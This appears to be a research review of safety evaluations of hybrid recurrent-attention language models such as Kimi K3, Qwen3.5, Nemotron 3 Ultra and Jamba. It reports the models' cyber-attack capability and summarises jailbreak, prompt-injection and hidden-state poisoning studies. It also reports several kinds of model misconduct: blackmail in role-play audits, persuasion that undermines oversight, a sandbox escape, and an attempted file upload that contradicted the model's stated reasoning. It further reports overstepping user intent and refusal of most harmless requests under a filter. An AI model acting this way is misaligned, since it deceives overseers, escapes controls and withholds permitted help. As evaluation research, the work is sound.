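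Moonshot's K3 scores well on long-context tasks. On BrowseComp, it scored 90.4 with its full million-token window and 91.2 when the software started compressing the history at 300,000 tokens, so it seems to lose little by working from a long, uncompressed history. However, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that the technical report gives benchmark scores at this length but no diagnostics of the mechanism behind them.

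Such diagnostics exist for other designs. Many Transformers put a large share of their attention on the first token, whatever it is, which researchers call an attention sink. In one comparison, adding a gate to the attention output cut that share from 46.7% to 4.8%. An equivalent check for K3 might measure separately how much of a system instruction its recurrent layers and its attention layers retain after a million tokens, which a benchmark score can't show.

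#### Warnings about K3's behaviour

The most useful safety information outside the technical report is in the limitations section of Moonshot's launch post, where the company warns of "excessive proactiveness". Because K3's training emphasised long and difficult tasks, the model may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when it meets a small problem or an unclear request. Moonshot advises customers who need an agent to stay within firm boundaries to state them in the system prompt or in AGENTS.md, an instruction file for coding agents.

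That advice works only if K3 keeps following an early instruction throughout a long task, but the instruction could fade from the recurrent state as the task goes on. Moonshot doesn't report how often K3 oversteps, with or without such instructions, or how that rate varies with the length of the text. The model card omits the warning.

Moonshot also warns that K3's output may become "highly unstable" if the software doesn't return all of the model's earlier reasoning to it at each turn. It attributes this to K3's training and doesn't mention the recurrent layers. Qwen gives the opposite instruction for Qwen3.5, saying that the conversation history should contain only final answers. A tester who runs both models through the same software would probably configure one of them wrongly. If that model is K3, a high rate of harmful answers might come from the missing reasoning.

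#### Refusals by rival models

K3's card gives refusal counts for other companies' models but not for K3. The counts come from Moonshot's own coding benchmark, which has 80 tasks, some related to cybersecurity and safety. Claude Fable 5 refused once and "hit 13 fallbacks", which apparently means that a safeguard switched the task to a weaker model. GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguard against cyber misuse stopped 10 tasks, and GPT-5.5 refused 3.

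Moonshot presumably disclosed these counts because refusals lower a rival's score. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64.8 and K3 scored 72.9 on the benchmark. If each of Sol's 10 blocked tasks scored zero, its average on the remaining 70 would be about 74, slightly above K3's average on the full set. The disclosure is therefore fair to Moonshot's competitors, and it also means that Moonshot was already tracking refusals on these tasks. K3 may have refused none of them, which would be informative, though some of the tasks could be legitimate security work that a model should do.

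Moonshot also reports abilities that could be dangerous, but presents them as achievements. According to the launch post, late in K3's development an early version of the model did most of the team's work optimising kernels, the small programs that run on graphics chips. The card gives K3 a score of 36.6 on PostTrainBench, which tests whether an agent can train another model. Claude Fable 5 scored 41.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 34.6. Safety evaluators watch such abilities because a model that speeds up AI research could also lead to more dangerous models sooner. Neither the card nor the launch post discusses that risk.

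### Kimi K3's cyber evaluation

Moonshot's main safety-relevant test is in the K3 technical report, released with the weights on 27 July 2026. According to ArXivIQ, the evaluation had two tiers. In the first, K3 searched open-source software for vulnerabilities and found 16 that were previously unknown. In the second, it had to turn vulnerabilities into working attacks. Some of these tasks required gaining higher privileges through the kernel, the core of an operating system, and K3 failed to produce a working exploit in 75% of them.

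K3 was therefore much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. ArXivIQ lists four reasons for the failures:

- K3 gained a foothold but could not complete the attack.
- It chose a poor strategy against the operating system's defences.
- It got stuck in unproductive debugging.
- It submitted an exploit without testing it properly.

None of the four is a refusal. The evaluation measured what K3 could do, not whether it would refuse a request to attack a hospital's network.

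Even with a 75% failure rate, K3 could be useful to an attacker with many targets if it succeeded on the other quarter of the tasks, and its weights are public. Better software around the model might fix some of the listed failures, such as submitting an exploit too early. However, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a separate joint test by the British and American government institutes, found K3 significantly below the newest frontier models.

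ArXivIQ does not state which version of K3 Moonshot tested. Oratis's notes describe nine specialist models, each trained for one domain at one level of reasoning effort, whose skills Moonshot then combined into the released model. If Moonshot tested a coding specialist, it could be better at writing exploits than the final K3, and the result would then overstate the released model's ability. A test of an early version might understate it. Effort level also matters, because the released model offers low, high and maximum effort, and all the scores on its card are for maximum.

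The abstract of Moonshot's technical report mentions evaluations of coding, agents, knowledge, reasoning and vision, but no safety tests. Oratis's overview of the evaluations adds the cyber test, third-party rankings and cost. These accounts suggest that refusals and jailbreaks were not a major part of the report, but a summary could easily omit a short section on them.

Ordinary safety tests can be run on K3. The developer of K2-Horizon, an unrelated family of models, ran the same 88 safety tasks on K3 as on its own models (*K2-Horizon*, 2026).

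### Moonshot's reporting before the switch

Kimi K2 had 1.04 trillion parameters, a 128,000-token context and ordinary attention in every layer, so the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) is the right baseline for K3. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) falls between them. Comparing either report with K3's card would be unfair because the card is short, and a decline in detail could simply reflect the format. The comparison has to be between full reports and cover refusals, jailbreaks, prompt injection and dangerous capabilities.

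K3's cyber evaluation alone doesn't show whether Moonshot's safety reporting grew or shrank. Alibaba's history doesn't show this either, because the two companies may have had quite different reporting habits before they adopted recurrent layers. The claim that safety reporting fell behind as companies adopted the new architecture therefore looks weak for Alibaba and remains unproven for Moonshot.

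A change in reporting would also be hard to attribute to the recurrent layers. Between K2 and K3, Moonshot nearly tripled the total parameters, extended the context eightfold and put much more emphasis on long tasks. Any of these changes could have led it to test different things. Moonshot could more easily isolate the effect of these layers by giving the same harmful requests to Kimi Linear and its matched full-attention model.

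### The four developers compared

The answers below apply to the listed documents. "Serving configuration" means the settings used for any safety test, or for the capability scores if there is no safety test.

| | AI21 | NVIDIA | Alibaba | Moonshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model** | Jamba 1.5 and 1.5a | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Qwen3.5 | Kimi K3 |
| **Documents** | Jamba 1.5 launch post (Aug 2024) and cards; Jamba 1.5a results (Apr 2025); Enkrypt case study (undated) | Family white paper (Dec 2025); Ultra report, main card and explainability subcard (2026) | Cards for the 397B and 4B models; launch post (Feb 2026) | Launch post (Jul 2026); card; abstract of the technical report (27 Jul 2026) and ArXivIQ's summary |
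| **Recurrent layers described?** | Partly: the launch post names the hybrid design, but the 1.5a results don't mention it | Yes, with the dimensions of the state | Yes, with the dimensions of the state | Yes, but the card omits the dimensions of the state |
| **Safety results?** | Yes: five categories, before and after retraining | None in the main card or report | None | Cyber ability only; no refusal rate for K3 in the card or launch post |
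| **Architecture-specific safety test?** | None | None | None | None in the card, launch post or summary |
| **Serving configuration stated?** | No | Yes, for capability scores | Partly: sampling settings and commands, but no fixed software version or state precision | Partly: precision of the weights and reasoning effort for capability scores; no model version for the cyber test in ArXivIQ's summary |

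## What outside testers found in released hybrids

Outside testers have filled some of the gaps in the developers' documents. They have measured how well Kimi K3 attacks computer networks, how its behaviour changes with its settings, and how well Qwen3.5 and Nemotron 3 Ultra resist manipulation. Several of the results are worrying, but none shows whether the recurrent layers are responsible, because the testers compared whole products that differ in many other ways.

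### Kimi K3's cyber abilities

UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government institutes that test AI models, published their assessment of K3 on 23 July 2026, a few days before Moonshot released the weights. They used two tests. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. A model gets credit for each stage it reaches, the last of which is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. The other test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

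| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 of 10 | – | Up to 7 of 10 |

The US score on ExploitBench and the zero for GLM-5.2 come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, a news report on the assessment.

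The gap in code execution is far too large to be due to chance. Even a model that succeeded 7% of the time would score zero on 41 tasks only about one time in twenty. The network results are less precise because they rest on ten attempts. TechInformed points out that the later steps take more work because they need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so a model that reaches step 17 has probably done less than half the job. But K3 did finish once, and the institutes concluded from this that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

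K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploits or offensive operations. This result can't be compared with the US models, because the institutes had switched off those models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability. The result is not unusual for an open-weight model. CAISI reached the same conclusion about GLM-5.2, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro as "largely unimpeded by safeguards". Neither model is a known hybrid.

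The assessment is also narrow. K3's hosting setup limited the institutes to selected cyber tests, so their estimate of its overall cyber ability depends on ExploitBench alone and has a wider margin of error than the other models' estimates. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 also covered jailbreaks, sensitive biology questions and agent hijacking, in which an attacker takes control of an agent through material it reads. The K3 assessment has no results on these. AISI said in July that it intended to test K3 on the same basis as other open models once the weights were public, but its blog had listed no fuller assessment by late October.

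The security company Irregular avoided the hosting problem by running K3 on its own machines. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 did well on short technical tasks and was the first open-weight model the company had tested to solve a challenge in CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attack scenarios. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on that set. K3 solved nothing in FrontierCyber, which tests open-ended vulnerability research on real targets. The article gives no success rates, so readers can't tell whether K3 solved one CyScenarioBench scenario or several.

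Irregular's most relevant finding is that K3 "maintained attack state" more consistently than GLM-5.2 in long sessions, meaning that K3 kept better track of the credentials, systems and failed approaches it had already dealt with. ("State" here doesn't refer to the model's recurrent state.) A model that quickly lost early text would struggle to do this, so the result is evidence against severe, general forgetting in K3. But the software around an agent can also keep notes for it, and Irregular doesn't describe how its software handled a session's history. Keeping track of an attack is also different from obeying a rule, because the agent needs the attack's details for its next step.

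The Decoder suggests that K3 may be strong at coding but weak at exploits because of its training data, rather than its layers. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for cyberattacks, so those outputs would contain few examples of exploits. This explanation is speculation based on an allegation, but it fits the scores at least as well as any explanation based on recurrent memory.

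### One model with two sets of results

The broadest outside audit of K3's behaviour is *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), a single-author work published by Anzen Research. Agarwal ran the model in two configurations. In one, Moonshot hosted K3 with reasoning on and a filter screening the traffic. In the other, the cloud company Together hosted the published weights with reasoning off and no filter.

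| | Moonshot, reasoning on, filter | Together, reasoning off, no filter |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail in a role-play scenario | 4% | 22–26% |
| Honesty under pressure (higher is better) | 0.94 | 0.508 |
| Persuasion attempts on topics that undermine control | 7% | 95% |
| Harmful requests refused | 98% | 86.5% |
| Harmless requests refused | 70% | 4% |

The blackmail figures come from 100 runs in each configuration, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The range of 22% to 26% comes from scoring the same runs in two ways. A classifier counted 22 cases, and a language model judge counted 26. An appendix to the audit labels this range as the spread between the two configurations, which contradicts the results section. K3 never leaked documents or caused a death in two related scenarios.

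Agarwal's main conclusion is that a single score for K3 would mislead, and the table supports it. The table doesn't show why the scores differ, because the host, the filter and the reasoning mode all changed together. Each had two options, and Agarwal ran two of the eight possible combinations.

In the Moonshot configuration, 93.1% of harmless questions from a biology test got empty answers, as did most of the harmless requests in the refusal test. An empty answer contains no blackmail or lies, so the filter might improve the blackmail and lying scores without the model behaving any better.

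Reasoning could also matter, since a model that reasons before answering may recognize that it is being tested. Agarwal read 100 K3 episodes by hand, and every one contained an explicit statement that the scenario was a test. In 53 of them, K3 also named Anthropic, whose researchers had published the original scenarios. Agarwal attributes the changes in blackmail and honesty to the reasoning mode, but the audit can't support this because the filter changed at the same time.

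For a hybrid, changing the host can also change how the server stores and restores the recurrent state. Agarwal names the hosts and the format of the weights but not the precision of the state. That precision probably mattered little, because every test was a single exchange without tools, too short for rounding errors to build up. Such short tests also couldn't have detected a rule losing its effect over a long text.

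Among the models Agarwal ran for comparison, GPT-4o blackmailed in 13% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 98%. Their honesty scores were 0.54, 0.85 and 0.43, respectively. K3 fell within these models' range on blackmail in both configurations, and on honesty in the less favourable one. It was also unremarkable on StrongREJECT, a jailbreak test where lower is better, scoring 0.048 compared with 0.053 for GPT-4o and 0.032 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

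This audit is small and needs replication. Its limitations section has a heading but no text, and Moonshot had not yet replied to Agarwal when the audit came out. Agarwal published logs of the runs, but the item-by-item answers behind K3's scores on biology and cybersecurity knowledge are missing.

### Tests of Qwen3.5 and Nemotron 3

Alibaba's model card for Qwen3.5 has no jailbreak results, and outside researchers' results disagree sharply. *aiXamine* (2026), which compares models on safety, security and privacy, scores four Qwen3.5 models between 98.57 and 99.24 out of 100 for resisting jailbreaks, compared with 98.46 for Claude 4.5 and 90.21 for GPT-5. On PAIR, an automated attack that adapts to the model's answers, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 scored 98.

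*SafeRI* (2026) tested the same 9B model against PAIR, using requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful prompts. The attack succeeded about 20% of the time on the first try and about 25% of the time within ten tries. If a score of 98 in *aiXamine* means that 2% of attacks succeeded, the two results differ by a factor of ten, even though both papers tested the same model against PAIR. PAIR tests can differ in their prompts, the model that generates the attacks and the rule for judging success. Comparing a hybrid's score from one paper with a Transformer's score from the other could therefore make architecture appear to have a large effect in either direction.

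*EvoSafeHarness* (2026) reports how often prompt injection succeeded against Nemotron 3 Ultra, a kind of figure that NVIDIA's main documents lack. The researchers ran Ultra as an agent in three settings (a file system, finance and telecoms), with 35 direct and 35 indirect attacks in each. Without any defence, 70.5% of the direct attacks and 48.6% of the indirect ones succeeded. Ultra was one of the most vulnerable models in the study.

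The attention-only Kimi K2.5 did about as badly, with 71.4% of direct attacks succeeding. If both averages cover 105 attacks, the two models differ by one successful attack. Among these outside tests, this is the closest to a comparison across architectures, since one team ran both models, and it gives no sign that the hybrid is weaker. But the models come from different companies, so better safety training in Ultra could be masking a harmful effect of its recurrent layers, or worse training could be masking a helpful one.

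The study's main result came from changing the software around the model, not Ultra's layers. After the researchers searched for a protective setup for each setting, the success rate of direct attacks on Ultra fell to 2.9% and that of indirect attacks to 8.6%, while Ultra's success rate on harmless tasks rose slightly, from 87.8% to 90.0%.

### Escapes and rare actions

Two incidents involving hybrids made the news in 2026. In August, the security firm Frontier Security said that K3 had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed test environment, that came from AISI. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) quotes the firm's founder, Yaron Singer, who said that K3 lacks guardrails and is therefore "a very good hacking model". Unlike models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in earlier incidents, K3 didn't then attack anyone. Semafor's *Chinese AI model breaks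 through constraints* (2026) says this was because the answers to the test were freely available online. Whether a model escapes also depends on how well the testers built the sandbox.

The other incident involved Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the hybrid Alibaba released as a preview of its Qwen4 design. Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* reports that the model tried to send a file to a storage server in Beijing during a security test, just after writing in its reasoning that it would use no tools. Cohere's sandbox blocked the attempt. Constantin (2026) writes in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* that such behaviour appeared in fewer than one call in 100,000, and that a second run of the same prompt went normally. At that rate, a service with 10 million agent turns a week could have up to 100 such calls in that time.

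Cohere sells competing models, and it says that it can't tell a leftover from training apart from a deliberate attempt to call home. The mismatch between reasoning and action deserves attention, but it isn't evidence of the deeper unwritten reasoning that recurrent layers might allow, because sending a file takes very little planning and Cohere's published figures don't include an attention-only version of the model. An ordinary safety test would also be very unlikely to catch something this rare. A model that misbehaves once in 100,000 calls has about a 1% chance of doing so in 1,000 calls.

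### Why comparing K3 with its predecessor doesn't settle the matter

Neither Agarwal nor the two government institutes varied K3's attention design or discussed it. The obvious way to get at the question from outside is to compare K3 with an earlier Kimi model that uses attention in every layer. Agarwal cites a possible baseline, *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* (2026) by Yong, Mahajan and colleagues. But any difference between the two models has at least two parts:

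K3's score − K2.5's score = effect of the recurrent layers + effect of everything else that changed

One measured difference can't determine both terms. "Everything else" includes K3's size, training data, post-training for long tasks and Attention Residuals, as well as any difference in how the testers ran the two models. Agarwal's figures show how much the testing setup can matter. If K2.5 blackmailed in 10% of runs, K3 would have a lower blackmail rate than its predecessor in one configuration and more than twice its predecessor's rate in the other.

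Official tests of the Kimi line have the same problem. CAISI used CVE-Bench and Cybench as cyber benchmarks for the earlier Kimi K2 Thinking, but neither appears in the K3 assessment.

Jailbreak results from different tests are even easier to misread as an effect of architecture. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) found that Moonshot's attention-only Kimi K2.6 gave unsafe answers less often with jailbreaks than when asked plainly, although the unsafe rate across all the systems tested rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports a test by the research organisation FAR.AI of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a hybrid. The model complied with only 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but with up to 99.4% when jailbreaks were used. Side by side, these numbers could suggest that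 Moonshot's models lost their resistance to jailbreaks when the company adopted recurrent layers.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro shows why that conclusion doesn't follow. It has no DeltaNet layers, yet it too gave fewer unsafe answers under attack in the MLCommons test. But FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports attack success rates of 98% to 100% on it. It looks as resistant as K2.6 in the MLCommons test and as vulnerable as K3.1 Pro in FAR.AI's, so the choice of attacks can explain the whole contrast.

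Results can also change while the recurrent layers stay the same. K3.1 Pro keeps K3's 69 recurrent layers, and Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes it as the same base with much more reinforcement learning. Moonshot says it deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights. Even so, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found it level with that June 2026 Anthropic model on three new simulated networks, whereas K3 had been well behind the leading US models in July. Because the networks are different, the size of the improvement is unknown. K3.1 Pro's attention layers are also now sparse, but sparse attention mainly saves computation, so more training is the likelier cause of the improvement.

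A fair Transformer baseline for a hybrid has to share its developer's data and safety training as well as its general ability. *Safety, or Just Capability* (2026) examined 41 model endpoints from 12 developers and found that models with similar scores on knowledge tests differed in safety between developers. Among models from the same developer, the correlation between capability and safety averaged close to zero.

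## Controlled comparisons of robustness

The safety experiment that comes closest to a fair comparison uses two older research models of the same size, trained on the same text, one with only recurrent layers and the other with only attention layers. Le Mercier and colleagues at Ghent University used this pair to study hidden-state poisoning, in which a short phrase makes a recurrent layer lose most of the information it holds about earlier text. They posted the study in January 2026 and later revised it. They give good evidence that such phrases harm the purely recurrent model, but much weaker evidence for their claim that hybrids inherit the weakness because of their architecture.

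### The matched pair

The recurrent model is Mamba-2.8b and the attention model is Pythia-2.8b. Both have 2.8 billion parameters and were trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. Neither has had instruction or safety training.

In the retrieval task, a model reads the abstract of a machine-learning paper, then a poisoning phrase, then six unrelated abstracts. It then answers two true-or-false questions about the first abstract. The researchers used 120 abstracts from a 2025 conference, too recent for the models to have seen in training. They tried seven phrases and compared each with a clean run that had no phrase. Guessing gets half the answers right, so they converted accuracy into a skill score:

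skill = (accuracy − 0.5) / 0.5

A perfect model scores 1 and a guessing model scores 0. The researchers count anything below zero as zero.

Mamba's skill fell 62%, from 0.242 on clean prompts to an average of 0.091 with the phrases. The percentage is large because Mamba had little skill to begin with. It got 149 of 240 answers right on clean prompts and about 131 with a phrase. Across all versions of the prompt, five of the seven phrases lowered accuracy by 5.0 to 8.1 points, too much to attribute to chance. The other two lowered it by less than 2 points, which could be chance.

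The 62% also comes from the version of the prompt in which Mamba lost the most. In other versions, which added a warning at the start, a reminder before the questions, or both, Mamba's skill fell by 37% to 43% on average. The reminder helped even without an attack, raising the score to 0.275, while the warning lowered it to 0.192.

Pythia's skill score rose under attack, from 0.033 to about 0.053 when the phrases were added. The study reports a 41% rise, but these scores, from its own table, give 59%. Either way, the rise amounts to about five more correct answers out of 480, which is well within chance. Pythia was barely better than guessing before the attack, so its score had little room to fall.

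Le Mercier and colleagues saw this problem and added SmolLM3-3B, a much more capable Transformer of similar size. It stayed close to a perfect score throughout. The table shows the results without added instructions, except for Mamba-2 and Nemotron, which the researchers ran only with the reminder.

| Model | Layers | Instruction-tuned | Clean skill | Skill with the seven phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
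| Mamba-2.8b | Recurrent | No | 0.242 | 0.017–0.200 |
| Mamba-2-2.7b | Recurrent | No | 0.117 | 0.058–0.267 |
| Pythia-2.8b | Attention | No | 0.033 | 0.004–0.138 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Attention | Yes | 1.000 | 0.983–1.000 |
| Jamba-1.7-Mini | Hybrid | Yes | 1.000 | 0.992–1.000 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | Hybrid | Yes | 0.892 | 0.683–1.000 |

The table fits two explanations equally well. The researchers conclude from SmolLM3 that the difference is architectural, but capable, instruction-tuned models may resist these phrases whatever types of layers they use. Jamba did just as well as SmolLM3, although most of its layers are recurrent.

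Six of the phrases left Nemotron-3-Nano at or slightly above its clean score, but one cut its skill from 0.892 to 0.683, or from about 227 correct answers to 202. That is the largest effect of a simple phrase on either hybrid, and the test is worth repeating with more phrases.

The Mamba-2 results are hard to interpret because the model's accuracy started close to chance. Three of the seven phrases raised its score and four lowered it. The researchers then tried 95 more phrases, and 37 of them brought the score to zero. A model that guessed would score zero on about half of all phrases, since any accuracy at or below 50% counts as zero. All 37 phrases shared a structure, which suggests a real effect, but a model that started well above chance would give a much better measurement of it.

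The revised paper also documents a scoring error that could easily have produced a false result. For one of the seven phrases, a simple script that separates the answer from the prompt by counting characters cuts off the first letter of each answer. "True" becomes "rue", and the script marks all 960 of Mamba's answers as wrong. Scored properly, Mamba got 59.7% right with this phrase, against 61.5% on clean prompts. The same error affects Transformers, so a tester who checked only the recurrent model could wrongly blame its architecture.

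### Prompt injection in Jamba and Llama

The main evidence about hybrids comes from a second experiment, in which Le Mercier and colleagues ran Jamba-1.7-Mini and two of Meta's Llama models, which are Transformers, on a public benchmark of prompt injection. In each test, the text that the user asks the model to process contains a hidden instruction to do a different task. For example, the user may ask for the sentiment of a review that contains an instruction to detect spam. The attack succeeds if the model does the hidden task. An attacker can also put a lead-in before the hidden instruction, and the researchers regard these lead-ins as similar to poisoning phrases. The benchmark has three types of lead-in and a combination of all three.

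| Lead-in | Jamba-1.7-Mini | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.490 | 0.403 | 0.272 |
| Type 1 | 0.565 | 0.467 | 0.388 |
| Type 2 | 0.612 | 0.498 | 0.142 |
| Type 3 | 0.713 | 0.380 | 0.398 |
| All three | 0.743 | 0.510 | 0.165 |

The combined lead-in raised the success rate on Jamba from 0.490 to 0.743. It raised the rate on the smaller Llama from 0.403 to 0.510 but lowered it on the larger one from 0.272 to 0.165. The researchers describe this as clean evidence of a weakness specific to recurrent layers.

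For each lead-in type taken separately, however, at least one of the Transformers reacted about as strongly as Jamba in relative terms. Type 3 multiplied the success rate by 1.455 on Jamba and by 1.463 on the larger Llama, although Jamba's rise was bigger in absolute terms (22 points against 13). Type 2 multiplied it by 1.249 on Jamba and 1.236 on the smaller Llama. Type 1 had its greatest relative effect on the larger Llama.

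The two Llamas also differ more from each other than the smaller one differs from Jamba, although both Llamas use attention throughout. Le Mercier and colleagues trace the larger Llama's low score to type 2, which alone cut the success rate to 0.142. They attribute this to the model's strong alignment, which comes from training.

One way to estimate the effect of Jamba's design is to take the rise in its success rate and subtract the rise for a Transformer:

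- compared with the smaller Llama: (0.743 − 0.490) − (0.510 − 0.403) = 0.146
- compared with the larger Llama: (0.743 − 0.490) − (0.165 − 0.272) = 0.360

The experiment can't show how much of Jamba's vulnerability comes from its Mamba layers, because the estimate more than doubles when the baseline changes and neither Llama shares Jamba's developer, data or post-training. Jamba is still clearly easy to attack this way, and that matters to anyone deploying it, whatever the cause.

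One unusual phrase made Jamba fail the retrieval task completely. The phrase contained a special token, a reserved symbol that marks structure in a model's training text. It also reduced Mamba's and Pythia's scores to zero, and Pythia has no recurrent layers, so the failure can't be evidence of a weakness found only in those layers. Pythia is a weak counterexample because it could barely do the task to begin with. Nemotron is a better one, since it is a hybrid and still scored 0.958 with the same phrase. The two Llamas and SmolLM3 also withstood the phrase. The researchers call this a mixed failure and don't base their case on it.

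### The argument from mechanism

In response to objections about their choice of models, Le Mercier and colleagues say they know of no open, instruction-tuned Mamba of SmolLM3's size, so they can't run a size-matched comparison. They say their claim rests on the mechanism instead.

Part of that mechanism has been proved. If some tokens shrink the recurrent state, a long enough run of them leaves less of the old content than the last token adds. This holds for Mamba and Mamba-2, though in Mamba-2 an attacker has to shrink the state in many heads at once. The proof doesn't establish that the run will be short, and a state that fades slowly could survive thousands of tokens. Whether a dozen tokens are enough depends on the trained weights and can only be determined by experiment. The proof also covers only the recurrent state, and a hybrid's attention layers can still access the original text.

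A comparison of two phrases with the same structure but opposite meanings provides better evidence. The hostile phrase lowered Mamba's accuracy by 7.5 points and the harmless one lowered it by 5.4, so the drop wasn't only a result of Mamba following an instruction to forget. This fits the idea that the phrase disrupts the state, though another kind of confusion could have the same effect.

The researchers also measured the activity of Mamba's middle layers just after each phrase and report that greater activity went with lower skill, with a correlation of −0.97 for the strongest layer. But the revised paper's skill scores and the activity levels it prints for this layer give a correlation between −0.10 and −0.40, depending on the version of the prompt. Scoring the phrase with the cut-off letters as zero brings the correlation for prompts with the reminder back to −0.97, so the published value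 probably predates the corrected scoring. Leaving that phrase out gives a correlation of −0.94 for prompts with the reminder and −0.66 for those with no added instruction. There may well be a relationship, but the evidence for it is only seven data points.

Even a perfect correlation would not show that the activity causes the forgetting. Le Mercier and colleagues acknowledge that showing this would require changing the activity while keeping the text the same. They also measured this only in Mamba-2.8b. The mechanism is a reasonable basis for thinking that a model without attention layers can be vulnerable, but nobody has shown that the same process made Jamba easier to attack.

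### CLASP, a proposed detector

If a company uses a hybrid to screen job applications, an applicant could hide a poisoning phrase in a résumé. *CLASP* (Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder, 2026) proposes a detector for this case. The detector runs each document through a separate Mamba model before the hybrid processes it, and a classifier uses the Mamba model's internal activity to flag suspicious tokens.

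The detector was tested on three copies of each of 2,483 résumés: one clean, one with poisoning phrases, and one with harmless phrases in the same places. The reported score, F1, combines the share of poisoned résumés that the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The false-alarm rates in the table are calculated from the published results, given that a third of the documents were poisoned.

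| Phrases in the test | F1 | Poisoned résumés caught | False alarms on other résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| All familiar from training | 99.3% | 99.4% | 0.4% |
| One unfamiliar phrase at a time | 96.9% | 96.3% | 1.1% |
| Hardest group of unfamiliar phrases | 82.2% | 82.6% | 9.2% |

In practice, far fewer than a third of applicants would try this. Suppose 10 résumés out of 10,000 contain a phrase. With familiar phrases, CLASP would catch nearly all 10 and wrongly flag about 40 honest applicants. With the hardest group, it would catch about 8 and wrongly flag about 920. Le Mercier and colleagues recommend that a person review every alarm. They note that semicolons and the pronoun "I" often cause false alarms, which could penalise applicants for their writing style or linguistic background.

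The researchers haven't tested CLASP on other kinds of documents or against attackers who know how it works. CLASP processes about 1,000 tokens per second, so a million-token text would take roughly 16 minutes. An alarm means that a text resembles phrases that disturb CLASP's own Mamba model. The researchers didn't test whether such a text would affect Jamba or Nemotron.

### The reported weakness of distilled hybrids

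Some hybrids are distilled, meaning that developers train them to imitate an existing model. Promptfoo's *Underestimated LLM Security Flaws*, an entry in a catalogue of model vulnerabilities, describes distilled Mamba hybrids as more susceptible to two kinds of prompt injection. Its example compares Llamba-3B with the Transformer Llama-3.2. It advises users in high-threat settings to prefer pure Transformers and warns that safety training "may not transfer effectively to Mamba components".

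The Promptfoo entry summarises *Towards Reliable and Practical LLM Security Evaluations via Bayesian Modelling* (Llewellyn, Gray and colleagues, 2025), which is more cautious than the entry. According to its abstract, some findings became less definitive once the researchers accounted for random variation in the models' answers. They found notably increased vulnerability to some attacks in both Transformers and Mamba variants, but Promptfoo reports only the Mamba result. The entry also cites no measurement of refusals before and after distillation, which would be needed to support the warning about safety training.

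The paper's method is useful for any comparison of this kind. Llewellyn and colleagues compare models that share training data, and separately models that perform equally well on a relevant task. They run every prompt several times. They also group prompts that mean nearly the same thing and estimate one success rate for each group:

x_i ~ Binomial(m_i, p_k)

Here x_i is the number of successful attacks in m_i attempts with prompt i, and p_k is the success rate for the group containing prompt i. If 90 of 100 prompts were rewordings of one attack, an ordinary analysis would count them as 90 separate pieces of evidence, making the result look far more certain than it is.

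This kind of overlap is common. Llewellyn and colleagues found clusters of closely related prompts in an attack set from Garak, a popular vulnerability scanner, and similar overlap in several other attacks.

### Does conversion preserve safety training?

Developers can also convert a finished Transformer into a hybrid by replacing its attention layers and training it a little more, which costs far less than training a new model. However, the conversion could damage expensive safety training that the original may have had, a risk that doesn't arise for a model built as a hybrid from the start.

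*Attention to Mamba* (Moudgil, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from Apple. The researchers first train a form of linear attention to imitate the original attention layers, then use the result as the starting point for a Mamba model without any attention. They converted Pythia-1B and judged success mostly by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text (lower is better). Perplexity rose only from 13.86 to 14.01, though some gaps appeared on tasks that require recalling earlier text. Pythia is a base model, so it had no safety training for the conversion to preserve.

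A small change in perplexity would be weak evidence about refusals anyway. Suppose conversion lowered the probability of the first word of a refusal from 98% to 50%, and one token in 10,000 of the test text was such a word. Perplexity, the standard measure of success, would rise only from 13.860 to about 13.861, even though the model could start complying with half of all harmful requests.

*Stuck on "A"* (2026) reports this kind of mismatch in a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters that was converted to Kimi Delta Attention. One training step cut the average prediction error by more than half, from 9.48 to 4.13, but the model's score on a multiple-choice knowledge test stayed at 25%, the level expected from guessing. The paper distinguishes lost knowledge from damage to the way the model expresses its answers. Refusals could also fail in both ways. A converted model might no longer recognise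 a harmful request, or it might recognise one and still not refuse.

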